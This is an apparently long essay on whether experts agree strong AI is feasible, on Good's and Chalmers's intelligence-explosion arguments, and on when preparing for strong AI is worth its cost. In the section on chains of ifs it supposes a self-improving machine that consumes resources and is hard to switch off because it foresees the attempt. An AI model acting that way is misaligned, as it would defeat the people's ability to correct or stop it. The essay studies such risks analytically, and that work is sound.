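Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. Two researchers could agree about everything that machines will do in 2040 and still give different dates for "high-level machine intelligence" because they define it differently. Müller and Bostrom defined it as a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, required a set of machines that could together do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Grace and colleagues' definition covered every task. Machines that did 95 percent of paid work very well and the rest badly would meet the 2019 definition, and probably Müller and Bostrom's, but not Grace and colleagues'.

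Experts disagree much less about whether strong AI is possible at all. Apart from the Dartmouth vote, where the question covered every aspect of intelligence, the largest share to say "never" was a quarter of Etzioni's fellows, and they were asked about superintelligence. This near-agreement could still be mistaken. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, one of Müller and Bostrom's respondents compared strong AI to the mathematician David Hilbert's hope of mechanizing mathematics, which looked far more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Gödel's theorem. The respondent didn't consider the theorem a barrier to AI, but thought it showed how one could come from an unexpected direction.

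A larger dispute is whether present methods are enough. In 2025 an AAAI panel on the future of AI research published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, in which 76 percent said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who expects a new method in 2028 could have given the same answer, so the figure doesn't show that three quarters of experts think AGI unlikely, though people sometimes cite it that way. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack an internal model of the world and can't plan. Yet Sarma and colleagues quote him as saying in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer.

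Müller and Bostrom's respondents had been just as unsure about methods. Almost a third thought a completely unknown method might be among the main contributors, and more respondents chose cognitive science (48 percent) than neural networks (40 percent) or large datasets (36 percent). Companies later built today's leading systems mostly from networks, data and faster hardware. Researchers who agreed that strong AI was possible therefore predicted poorly how engineers would approach it, which supports Wilks's worry about describing machines before anyone knows their design.

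Experts who agree about the technology can still disagree about its effects on society. An engineer may predict AGI by 2030 while an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Sarma and colleagues point out that both may be right, because a machine can exist for years before most firms use it. Opinions on danger differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, with LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero, though not because he thinks strong AI is impossible.

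People who urge early preparation do not always expect strong AI soon. Two of them wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that they expected it later than AI scientists tended to, but wanted research to start because they thought the research would take several decades. Bostrom also thought the median forecasts in his surveys put too little probability on late dates.

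### Disagreement that survives shared information

Sarma and colleagues think that shared definitions and evidence would remove only part of the disagreement. They report that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about dates and risks. Their report reviews other people's work and has no new data. Language models also wrote most of the text, which the researchers then checked, so its account of the evidence should be read with some care.

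The best evidence they cite is a forecasting tournament in which subject experts and people with excellent records at short-term prediction exchanged arguments for months and still disagreed substantially about AI. Grace and colleagues report that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median forecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Intelligent people can therefore share their reasons for months without coming close to agreement, though this disagreement was about risk and doesn't prove that argument would fail to settle a question about feasibility.

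Sarma and colleagues trace most of the remaining disagreement to three questions, which they call cruxes because a different answer would change someone's forecast. One is whether companies can reach AGI by training the present kind of network on more data with more computing power. Optimists point out that performance has improved in a regular way as companies increased both by several orders of magnitude. Doubters reply that models have failed on unfamiliar problems and on reasoning with many steps. They also cite an estimate that between 2026 and 2032 developers will use up the stock of good public text written by people. Some go further and argue that present systems can't make the conceptual leaps needed to invent their own successors. The mathematical results of 2026 count against the broadest form of this claim, though producing a new theorem doesn't show that a system can design a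 new kind of AI.

Experts also disagree about how quickly society would change once such machines existed. ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months, but American factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to show large gains in productivity. Evidence from early AI tools supports caution. In a randomized trial published in 2025, experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI than without it, but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. People who expect rapid change answer that such figures are weak evidence about machines that could handle their own installation and training. They may be right, but then no experience with weaker machines could settle the question.

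Finally, experts disagree about how fast machines would improve after reaching human level. Some think that machines able to do most AI research might make years of progress in months, perhaps inside a company before outsiders noticed. Others expect many small, visible steps, or think that shortages of hardware and data would hold progress back for a decade or more. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 75 percent chance within thirty years. Outsiders can't easily check who is right, because the best evidence is in companies' private records of how much AI research their machines already do.

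These are factual questions, so experts could eventually agree on the answers. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models that cost ten billion dollars or more to train can handle genuinely new problems. But some of the facts will become available only after companies have built the machines, which doesn't help anyone who wants agreement before discussing consequences.

### What an outsider can infer

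None of the median dates represents a consensus among the experts. Scott Alexander, on the blog Slate Star Codex, noted that in the 2016 survey a few researchers were practically certain of strong AI by 2035, while others gave it a chance of 20 percent or less by 2100. He concluded that researchers were very unsure, and that other people should be less certain too. This range of answers rules out both the claim that no serious researcher expects strong AI soon and the claim that all of them do.

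Low response rates make even the agreement that strong AI is possible less secure. Of the 193 fellows Etzioni polled, 20 said "never" and 113 didn't reply, so the share who would have said "never" could be anywhere from about 10 to 69 percent, though neither extreme is likely. Grace and colleagues paid people to take part and revealed little about the subject in advance, and they found no sign that the people who answered differed much from those who didn't. Still, people who think strong AI is nonsense are probably less likely to make a career of AI, so a poll of AI researchers may miss them however many reply.

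It is also unclear whether AI researchers are good at predicting when AI will arrive. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 past predictions and, as Sarma and colleagues report, found that expert predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Forecasters tended to predict that AI was about 15 to 25 years away, whatever year it was. If people say "about twenty years" in both 1970 and 2000, their answer can't depend much on what happened in between.

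The dataset was small, and later surveys don't fit this pattern very well. In 2016, researchers' combined forecast was that machines would beat people at every task in 45 years. That fell to about 38 years in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The forecast date moved thirteen years earlier between the last two surveys, which were little more than a year apart, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in that time. The researchers were responding to events, although this doesn't show that they responded by the right amount.

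A failed prediction about strong AI is evidence more about the forecaster than about whether strong AI is possible, though sceptics sometimes treat the record of such failures as a reason to think it impossible. Wilbur Wright, for example, said he had told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

Failed predictions are weak evidence about whether strong AI is possible. Suppose that in 1970 someone gave strong AI a 45 percent chance of arriving within twenty years, a 45 percent chance of arriving later and a 10 percent chance of being impossible. If it had not arrived by 1990, she should have raised her probability that it was impossible from 10 percent to 10/55, or about 18 percent. She had good reason to think that strong AI was harder than the optimists had believed, but she should still have thought it much more likely to be possible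 than not.

An outsider who wants expert agreement therefore has to decide which question experts should agree on. Most AI researchers probably accepted by 2013 that strong AI could someday exist, since only seven of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents that year said that its chance would never reach one half. At the end of 2026, researchers still hadn't agreed on a date or on whether present methods will suffice.

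## What can be known about consequences while the "if" is open

People can work out what strong AI would do before experts agree on when or how anyone will build it. A tenant can learn from her lease that she would owe three months' rent if she left early, and this is true and useful to know even if she never leaves. But she doesn't owe the money until she leaves, and in general a person can't conclude B from "if A, then B" without also knowing that A is true.

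Suppose an economist is 90 percent sure that office wages would fall if somebody built strong AI by 2040, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will. She can then put the chance of both at 9 percent. The overall chance that wages fall could still be anywhere from 9 to 99 percent, because they might also fall without strong AI. Even if she had no idea how likely strong AI was, she could keep her 90 percent estimate and improve it by studying what clerks do and what computing costs.

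Claims like hers usually depend on further conditions. Wages would probably not fall if running the machine cost more than hiring a clerk, or if the law kept firms from using it. Adding these conditions to the "if" makes the claim more likely to be true, but it then covers fewer cases. If the condition became "if somebody builds strong AI and nothing keeps wages up", the claim would be certain but uninformative.

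### Good's argument

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker. He published it in 1965:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
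4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind.

Good also thought that people would probably build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. They didn't, but this doesn't affect his argument, because no step depends on when or whether anyone builds the machine. A sceptic can accept the argument for the same reason. *Should we be afraid of AI?* quotes Good and calls true AI "utterly implausible", which is a reason not to expect the machine but doesn't settle what it would do if someone built it.

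The fourth step doesn't follow from the third alone, since a machine that can design better machines than people can might still be unable to design one better than itself. Chalmers (2010) addresses this in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first machine, it can't be better than the best machine people can design. So if it can design something better than that, it can design something better than itself.

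### Chalmers's version

Chalmers divided the argument into premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say where it went wrong. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
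2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" meant within centuries, and "soon" meant within decades. Only the first premise is a prediction that something will happen. Someone who is undecided about it can still conclude from the next two that, absent defeaters, AI would lead to AI++ within decades.

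The second premise depends on how people build the machine. Chalmers thought it would hold if they used an extendible method, meaning one they could easily improve to get more intelligent machines. Simulating a brain isn't clearly such a method, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning is more promising, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the machine for longer. Companies have repeatedly improved today's leading systems in these ways, so the second premise looks more likely to hold than it did in 2010.

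A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings, human or artificial, from using their ability to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest could be one. The phrase "absent defeaters" makes the premises much easier to defend, because Chalmers doesn't have to predict wars or laws and can argue only about what engineers and machines would be able to do.

The drawback is that the conclusion is no longer a forecast. Chalmers thought that people or machines might well choose not to go further, so anyone predicting whether AI++ will arrive has to estimate how likely that is. The phrase also makes the argument harder to test. If nobody had built AI++ by 2400, a defender could blame a defeater, and Chalmers admitted that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the ability was never there. These problems matter less to a government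 deciding whether to ban such research, because it mainly wants to know what would happen without a ban.

### Whether the terms mean anything

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in New York, complained that Chalmers wouldn't define AI, AI+ or AI++, and that the qualifier "absent defeaters" reduced the argument to saying that something is true unless something proves it false. He also thought Chalmers should have supported his claim himself rather than leaving others to disprove it.

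The published article answers much of this. It defines the three terms, argues for each premise and limits what counts as a defeater. For instance, a finding that machines cannot improve beyond human level would refute the second premise, but it would not count as a defeater.

But Pigliucci was right to worry about "intelligence". The definitions assume a scale on which people can compare a mouse, a physicist and a machine, and the choice of scale can change the result. Suppose four generations of machines score 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 on one test. Counting the zeros instead gives 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first set of scores looks like an explosion and the second like steady progress, though the machines are the same. Chalmers acknowledged the problem and said that the scale had to fit people's ordinary idea of intelligence reasonably well, but that requirement is vague.

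His better answer was to do without the word. The argument needs only some ability *G*, such as programming, that helps a machine create machines with more of the same ability. Let *G*(*x*) be how much of it a system *x* has, and *G*′(*x*) the most it could give to a system it creates. People must be able to create a machine with more of the ability than they have. And whenever a later system *a* has more of it than an earlier system *b*,

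*G*′(*a*)/*G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*)/*G*(*b*).

If the first machine has *δ* times its makers' ability, the second can have at least *δ*² times that ability, and the *n*th at least *δ<sup>n</sup>* times. If each generation improves by 10 percent, machines would be a hundred times better than people after 49 generations.

*The singularity overview and framework* (2012) concludes that the debate over whether general intelligence exists is a distraction. This is logically correct, but it leaves open the factual question of which other abilities would improve along with *G*. Chalmers thought science was more likely to improve with *G* than happiness was. GPT-6 Astra's uneven scores suggest that a machine can be far better at one kind of work than another, although scores on different tests are hard to compare.

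The inequality is the weakest part of the argument. Chalmers calls the idea behind it the proportionality thesis, and it fails if improvements get harder to find. If the first gain were 10 percent and each later gain were half the one before, every generation would be better than the last, but none would be more than about 21 percent better than the people who started the process. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that gains might shrink like this. Chalmers replied that he had defined each generation as improving by at least a fixed amount. That definition keeps the argument valid, but it doesn't show that machines could keep producing such generations.

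A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks suggested a good test of the thesis. People could define a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone expects this, probably because being taught by a teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't make someone a 10 percent better teacher, and because brains can learn only so much. Machines may not have the same limits, but because the two arguments have the same form, a defender of Good's argument has to show that they don't.

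### Taking the possibility seriously

The numbered premises were useful for separating the objections raised in a journal symposium on the article. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012) reports that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield doubted that anyone could simulate a brain, a possibility Chalmers uses to support the first premise. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, attacked the third by arguing that more intelligent machines might be only slightly better designers. The economist Robin Hanson accepted all three. Greenfield and Aleksander could both be called sceptics, but evidence that answered one objection might not affect the other.

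In 2012, Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his earlier article. McDermott had said that environmental catastrophe and nuclear war deserved more attention, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett had said the same of people's dependence on the Internet. Chalmers answered that one topic can be more important than another without making the other unimportant. If there was even a 1 percent chance of an intelligence explosion within a century, he thought, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands for the Internet and millions for the environment. He accepted that their thinking might not help, but said nobody could judge that without doing some of it.

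A hundred people is a modest request, and the point about competing topics is right, but the 1 percent estimate needs its own support. The reasoning from AI to AI++ doesn't provide it, so anyone who asked for the hundred people based only on that reasoning would be dropping the "if" in the way Nordmann described. Chalmers had separate reasons for the first premise, and in 2010 he gave human-level AI a better than even chance of arriving by 2100.

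### If strong AI is impossible

A more technical objection applies to every claim about the consequences of strong AI. On the standard account, developed by the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in all the possible worlds where A happens that are otherwise most like the actual world. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds to make the sentence false, so it is automatically true. If strong AI were impossible, it would therefore be true both that building it would lower wages and that building it would raise them.

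*Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French et al., 2017) illustrates how odd this is with the example of Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Mathematicians later proved that it can't be done. On the standard account, it is therefore true both that sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared if Hobbes had secretly succeeded and that they wouldn't have.

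The objection applies only to the strictest kind of impossibility. In *Counterpossibles in Science*, Jenny (2018) distinguishes what technology can't do, what the laws of nature forbid, and what would be impossible under any laws. Only the last kind leaves no possible worlds to consider, and most arguments against strong AI don't claim that it is impossible in that sense. Van Rooij and her co-authors grant that a human-like program exists and argue that nobody could find it in a realistic time, but there is a possible world in which an engineer types it by luck. Even Block's table, which is too big to fit in the universe, involves no contradiction.

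If strong AI required different laws of nature, claims about its consequences would not be trivially true, but they would be hard to assess, because a world with different physics might differ in many other ways. Strong AI in Searle's sense poses a more serious problem. If Searle is right, running a program could not be enough for understanding under any laws of nature, so the standard account makes every claim about what would follow from strong AI trivially true.

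Even then, the standard account may be wrong. Jenny's main example comes from computer science. The logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no step-by-step procedure can determine, for every sentence of a standard logical language, whether it is logically valid. Computer scientists still ask what else they could solve with such a procedure. They imagine a computer connected to a device, called an oracle, that gives the right answer for every sentence. That computer could also determine which programs eventually stop, but not which sentences of arithmetic are true. So one claim about what would follow from an impossible procedure is true and another is false, and researchers learned something by finding out which.

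Biologists seem to reason in a similar way. A standard equation for population growth treats the number of animals as changing smoothly, as if a population could gain a third of an animal. The equation implies that the population will approach the number its environment can support and won't die out. The experimental study *Counterpossibles in science* gave 86 biologists two claims about what would happen in a model with an impossible assumption, and they consistently judged one true and the other false.

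Philosophers still disagree about such cases. Timothy Williamson defends the standard account, and *The counterpossibles of science* criticizes the appeal to scientific practice. Berto and colleagues respond to the problem by adding impossible worlds to the possible ones. In their version, people can ignore the impossible worlds whenever the "if" describes something possible, so ordinary reasoning about snow and late trains does not change.

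People who study strong AI don't need to wait for this dispute to end. Nobody has proved strong AI impossible, and an economist who predicts lower wages bases that prediction on what machines and clerks cost. Those costs don't support the opposite prediction, however logicians treat the two claims. If somebody proved strong AI impossible, the economist's claim might become trivial, but nobody would need the prediction anymore.

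Even people who are sure that strong AI will never exist can say what would happen if somebody built it, without conceding that anybody might. English has a form of conditional for suppositions that the speaker believes are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that after saying "Bob never danced", it is odd to add "if Bob danced, Leland danced" but fine to add "if Bob had danced, Leland would have danced".

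### Which consequences need which kind of machine

Another common reason for dismissing the subject is that machines will never be conscious. How much this matters depends on the consequence.

| Consequence | What it requires | Does consciousness matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Performance at the jobs concerned, for less than people cost | No |
| Machine-led research | Performance at research | No |
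| Legal liability of the owner | A machine that causes harm, at any level of ability | No |
| Moral responsibility of the machine | Performance, plus some form of free choice | Disputed |
| Moral status of the machine | Experiences or interests of its own | Yes, on most views |

For the first two rows, Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour. He argued that machines whose output looked superintelligent would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. For example, an employer can replace a payroll office with a program without deciding whether the program understands what a salary is.

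A machine can be dangerous without feelings or the real malice that Searle had in mind. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, Michael Shermer argued that a computer would need emotions to want to turn the world into paperclips. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, answered a similar article by Shermer with the example of a bulldozer whose throttle is wedged forward with a shoe. The bulldozer could wreck a city without feeling anything. It can't plan, but a chess program, which hardly anyone thinks has feelings, reliably finds ways to win.

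The law can hold an owner liable for what a machine does, as it does with dogs. Holding the machine itself responsible is harder. Boden, in *What are the moral implications of intelligent AGI?*, notes that people connect moral responsibility with freedom, conscious choice and having a self. She thinks a human-level machine could have the planning and reasoning that make people freer than crickets, and so could have the same freedom, unless freedom also requires felt experience. Legislators could avoid that question, since courts can already fine companies, which have no felt experience.

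Doubts about consciousness matter most in the last row. Boden thinks people would feel obliged to respect a machine's interests if those interests mattered to it, and that they would judge this largely by whether they thought it had feelings. A machine with feelings wouldn't have to be strong AI in the performance sense. If engineers built one that could suffer as a dog does, people might owe it some care even if it couldn't do any office work, while they might owe nothing to a machine that did all the office work without feeling anything.

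Someone who is certain that machines can't be conscious can therefore drop the last row and perhaps the fourth, but she still has to think about jobs, research and who pays for the damage.

### Long chains of ifs

In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2014) compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about faster-than-light travel. If somebody described enough nightmares that might follow from misusing faster-than-light travel, he said, people would want to stop all research on it and forget about climate change. His warning about vivid stories is fair, but known physics appears to rule out faster-than-light travel, while brains show that physics allows human-level intelligence.

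Winfield had a better argument, which Shermer quotes. Disaster would require people to build a machine equal to a person, and that machine would have to understand fully how it worked and make itself superintelligent. It would then have to start consuming resources, by accident or out of malice, and people would have to fail to switch it off. Winfield concluded that the risk was "improbable".

A conditional assessment grants that people build the machine, which leaves four steps. Winfield gave no percentages, but suppose each step has a 50 percent chance. The chance of all four is

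0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

or 6.25 percent. This is a useful correction for anyone who finds each step plausible and concludes that the whole story is. But the number of steps means little by itself. A commuter's journey might have twenty steps, each with a 99 percent chance of going well, and she would still arrive without trouble about 82 percent of the time.

The calculation is also correct only if each 50 percent is the chance of a step *given that the earlier ones have happened*. People who consider the steps separately can easily miss this. A machine that fully understood how it worked would be more likely to succeed in improving itself, and a superintelligent machine would be harder to switch off, because it might foresee the attempt. If those two steps have an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the result is

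0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16.

Dependence between the steps can also lower the figure. People who saw a machine rapidly improving itself might watch it more closely and switch it off sooner. If someone knows only that each step has a 50 percent chance when considered separately, the chance of all four could be anything from zero to 50 percent.

Winfield's chain also describes only one way of reaching superintelligence. Aleksander thought that designers would need complete knowledge of their own minds to build a machine more intelligent than people. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution might get there by a route quite different from human intelligence. A machine that improved itself by such methods might not need to understand itself fully either. People could also do the improving themselves. In the last calculation, the machine's own efforts produce a superintelligence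 with a chance of 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent. Suppose human engineers have a separate 30 percent chance of producing one. The chance that at least one of these routes succeeds is

1 − (0.6 × 0.7) = 0.58,

and with the last two steps unchanged, the chance of disaster is 0.58 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 23 percent.

These percentages are invented, and someone who thought people would almost certainly manage to switch the machine off could get well under 1 percent by the same method. Each percentage also assumes that people have already built a machine equal to a person. If the chance of that were one in ten, the 23 percent would become 2.3 percent.

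## How probable strong AI must be to deserve preparation

A government can accept that strong AI would put clerks out of work and still not know whether to spend money on the problem this year. That depends partly on whether strong AI is likely enough for preparing to be worth the cost, so the government doesn't need an exact probability.

### The threshold

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for such decisions. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, imagine a governor who can spend *C* to evacuate a coastal city and avoid a loss *L* if a hurricane hits. She should evacuate when the probability of the hurricane exceeds *C*/*L*. If evacuating costs a tenth of the loss it would avoid, the threshold is 10 percent, even though the hurricane would then miss nine times in ten.

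The rule holds only if the precaution prevents the whole loss. Preparing for strong AI would probably prevent only part of it, so the formula needs another term. Let *p* be the probability that strong AI arrives in the period the government is planning for, *L* the loss it would cause, *c* the cost of preparing and *r* the fraction of the loss that preparing prevents.

1. If the government doesn't prepare, its expected loss is *pL*.
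2. If it prepares, it pays *c* for certain and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *r*)*L*.
3. Preparing is better when *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *c* < *prL*.
4. So preparing is worth it when *p* > *c*/(*rL*).

Suppose preparing costs 1 unit (say, a billion dollars) and would prevent 2 percent of a 1,000-unit loss if strong AI arrives. Preparing would then save 20 units, so the threshold probability is 1/20, or 5 percent. These numbers are invented, as are the experts' estimates used with them below.

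Doctors use a formula of the same form. In Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), *The threshold model revisited*, the threshold for treating a patient is the harm the treatment does, divided by the product of the harm of the disease and the fraction of it that treatment prevents. They warn against counting an outcome in both the probability and the loss, a mistake people could easily make about strong AI. Suppose strong AI had a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 10,000 units. Then *L*, the expected loss if strong AI arrives, is 1,000 units. Someone who also took *p* to be the probability of the disaster would count the one-in-ten chance twice and underestimate the benefit of preparing by a factor of ten.

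The threshold also depends heavily on *r*, which may be harder to estimate than *p*. If preparing removed only 0.2 percent of the loss, the threshold would be 50 percent, and if it removed 20 percent, the threshold would be 0.5 percent. Settling whether strong AI is possible therefore wouldn't resolve every disagreement about preparing for it. Two officials could agree about when it will arrive but disagree about whether to prepare, because one of them thinks laws written in advance rarely work.

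### When disagreement matters

Suppose 80 percent of experts put the probability of strong AI at 40 percent and the other 20 percent put it at 1 percent. The average is 32.2 percent, far above the 5 percent threshold. If only 10 percent of experts say 40 percent and the rest say 1 percent, the average is 4.9 percent, just below the threshold. Raising that 10 percent to 11 percent would bring the average to about 5.3 percent.

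| | 80% of experts say 40%, 20% say 1% | 10% of experts say 40%, 90% say 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 32.2% | 4.9% |
| Expected gain from preparing now | 5.44 units | −0.02 units |
| Better choice now | Prepare | Don't prepare |
| Value of learning which group is right | 0.16 units | 0.70 units |
| Value of learning whether strong AI will arrive | 0.68 units | 0.93 units |

In the first case, the experts disagree sharply, but a government can prepare without waiting for them to agree. It would change its mind only if the share of experts who say 40 percent fell to about one in ten. In the second case, its decision depends on the dispute.

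The last row of the table gives the most that settling feasibility could be worth. It assumes that an inquiry can establish for certain, before the government has to decide, whether strong AI will arrive. In the first case the government would prepare anyway, so the inquiry helps only if it shows that strong AI will not arrive, which saves the 1 unit that preparation would have wasted. The chance of that is 67.8 percent, so the answer is worth 0.68 units. In the second case the government would otherwise do nothing, so the inquiry helps only if it shows that strong AI will arrive. The chance of that is 4.9 percent, and preparing would then gain 20 − 1 = 19 units, so the answer is worth 0.93 units.

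The value of this answer is highest at the threshold, where it is 0.95 units. It falls to about a tenth of a unit if the probability is 90 percent or 0.5 percent, because the government then already has a good idea of what to do. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) reports proofs of the same pattern for a wider class of decisions. Under certain assumptions, perfect information is worth most to someone indifferent between two options.

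An inquiry that only established which group of experts was right would be worth less, 0.70 units in the second case and 0.16 in the first, because even the optimists give strong AI just a 40 percent chance. Imperfect information can be worth surprisingly little. In Bickel's example, an oil company is considering a well with an expected profit of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million. If the company doesn't mind risk, knowing the well's true value before drilling would be worth about $4 million. By his formula, a survey with a correlation of 0.5 with the true value would be worth only about $0.8 million.

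Medicine has a practical version of this reasoning. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes two probability thresholds. A doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower one, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the higher one. Similarly, a perfectly reliable study of strong AI that cost 0.7 units would be worth buying if the probability of strong AI were between about 3.7 and 30 percent. The government with the 4.9 percent average should therefore commission the study, and the one with the 32.2 percent average should prepare without it.

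This is a good argument for the feasibility-first view, and it doesn't assume that speculation is improper. Near the threshold, finding out whether strong AI is coming can be worth more than preparing for it, but only if the answer arrives in time. Suppose the inquiry took ten years, and preparing after that would remove only 1 percent of the loss instead of 2. In the first case, waiting would be worth 2.90 units, much less than the 5.44 from preparing now. In the second, waiting would still be worth 0.44 units. If the inquiry ended only when somebody switched on a strong AI, and preparing was useless by then, waiting would be worth nothing in either case.

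### Averaging the experts

These averages depend on the strong assumption that a group's chance of being right equals its share of the experts. If nine experts in ten say 1 percent because they all learned the same argument from the same textbook, their answers together give only one reason for doubt.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that taking an ordinary average of experts' probabilities can be justified as a procedure, but not as a way of reaching the truth. The right method depends on whether the experts have the same evidence. Suppose two doctors think a patient has a 50 percent chance of having flu, and each raises her estimate to 80 percent after seeing a test result. If the results come from two independent tests, someone who hears both estimates should put the chance at about 94 percent. If both doctors saw the same result, the second opinion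 adds nothing, and the listener should put the chance at 80 percent.

For people who share their evidence, Dietrich and List favour a geometric average, which for a yes-or-no question amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds. It gives 22.4 percent in the first case above and 1.5 percent in the second, so neither decision changes. But if 20 percent of experts said 40 percent and the rest said 1 percent, the ordinary average would be 8.8 percent and the geometric average 2.3 percent, and a government could justify either decision by choosing which average to use.

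An estimate of 0 percent, which some doubters might prefer, is hard to justify even with a proof that strong AI is impossible. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Sven Ove Hansson points out that experts have made mistakes before, and that a rational decision maker should allow for more of them. Suppose an expert is 95 percent sure that her proof is sound, and without it would give strong AI a 40 percent chance. Her overall estimate should be 5 percent of 40 percent, or 2 percent. A person who starts at exactly zero also can't learn from evidence. The usual rule for revising a probability multiplies it by a number that reflects the evidence, so her estimate would stay at zero whatever machines engineers showed her.

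Sceptics concede little by giving strong AI a small probability instead of zero. In the example, someone who says 1 percent and someone who says one in a billion both decide not to prepare. If the 90 percent of experts who said 1 percent had said zero, the average would have fallen only from 4.9 to 4 percent.

### Mere possibilities

A sceptic may accept the formula and object that people rarely use it. They say that strong AI *could* cause a disaster, and go straight to what everyone should do about it. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005), Hansson calls this a mere-possibility argument. Its negative version goes:

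1. *A* can lead to *B*.
2. *B* should not happen.
3. Therefore people should not do *A*.

But anyone can make up as many of these arguments as they like. Almost any action, or even doing nothing, could start a quarrel that ends in a war.

Hansson doesn't reject all such arguments. He imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol and, for fun, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger. Somebody warns him that it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he should obviously put it down. The threshold in the formula is close to zero here, because putting the pistol down takes almost no effort and removes the whole danger. Most preparations for strong AI take more effort and achieve less, so they need better evidence than the warning did.

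Hansson proposes two tests for deciding when a possibility counts. The first is to look for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and as important. Insect-sized flying robots could attack people, but they could also gather intelligence that makes war less likely. Similarly, strong AI might start a war or help diplomats prevent one. Neither possibility supports a policy unless someone gives a reason to expect it more than the other. The prediction that office wages would fall does better on this test, because the costs of machines and clerks give a reason to expect lower wages and none to expect higher ones.

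The test also applies to preparations. If a law is as likely to add 2 percent to the loss as to remove 2 percent, its expected *r* is zero, so it would not be worth passing no matter how probable strong AI is.

Hansson's second test is whether the effect is just as likely without the supposed cause. He applies it to the worry that nanotechnology will create a "nano divide" between people who have it and people who don't. Almost any useful new technology could do that, so it is no special reason to oppose nanotechnology. Some worries about strong AI fail the same test. Weaker programs could also put clerks out of work, so job losses are a poor argument against strong AI in particular, but the fact that they could happen anyway can strengthen the case for preparing. If retraining clerks would recover half its cost even without strong AI, the threshold in the example falls from 5 to 2.5 percent.

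Hansson suggests taking possibilities that pass both tests more seriously if they are novel, have no clear limits in space or time, or interfere with complex systems that are in balance. Strong AI is novel, and people could copy the programs anywhere. But these features mostly show how large the loss could be and how hard it would be to contain. They are a reason to estimate the probability, but they can't replace that estimate.

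### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The formula is alarming because its threshold falls as the loss rises, so anyone can justify preparing at any probability above zero by naming a large enough loss.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned this problem into a story about the philosopher Blaise Pascal. The name comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and claims to have magical powers to repay him. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise. He values the wallet at one happy day, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. The expected return is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

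Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that Pascal overlooks the possibility that another stranger might give him just as many happy days for *refusing*. He has no reason to think this less likely, so the two possibilities cancel out and he should keep his wallet. This is close to Hansson's first test. Hiller and Hasan don't dismiss the mugger's offer merely because its probability is tiny, since small chances can matter when they don't fully cancel out. For example, a drive to work has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the driver should count the difference.

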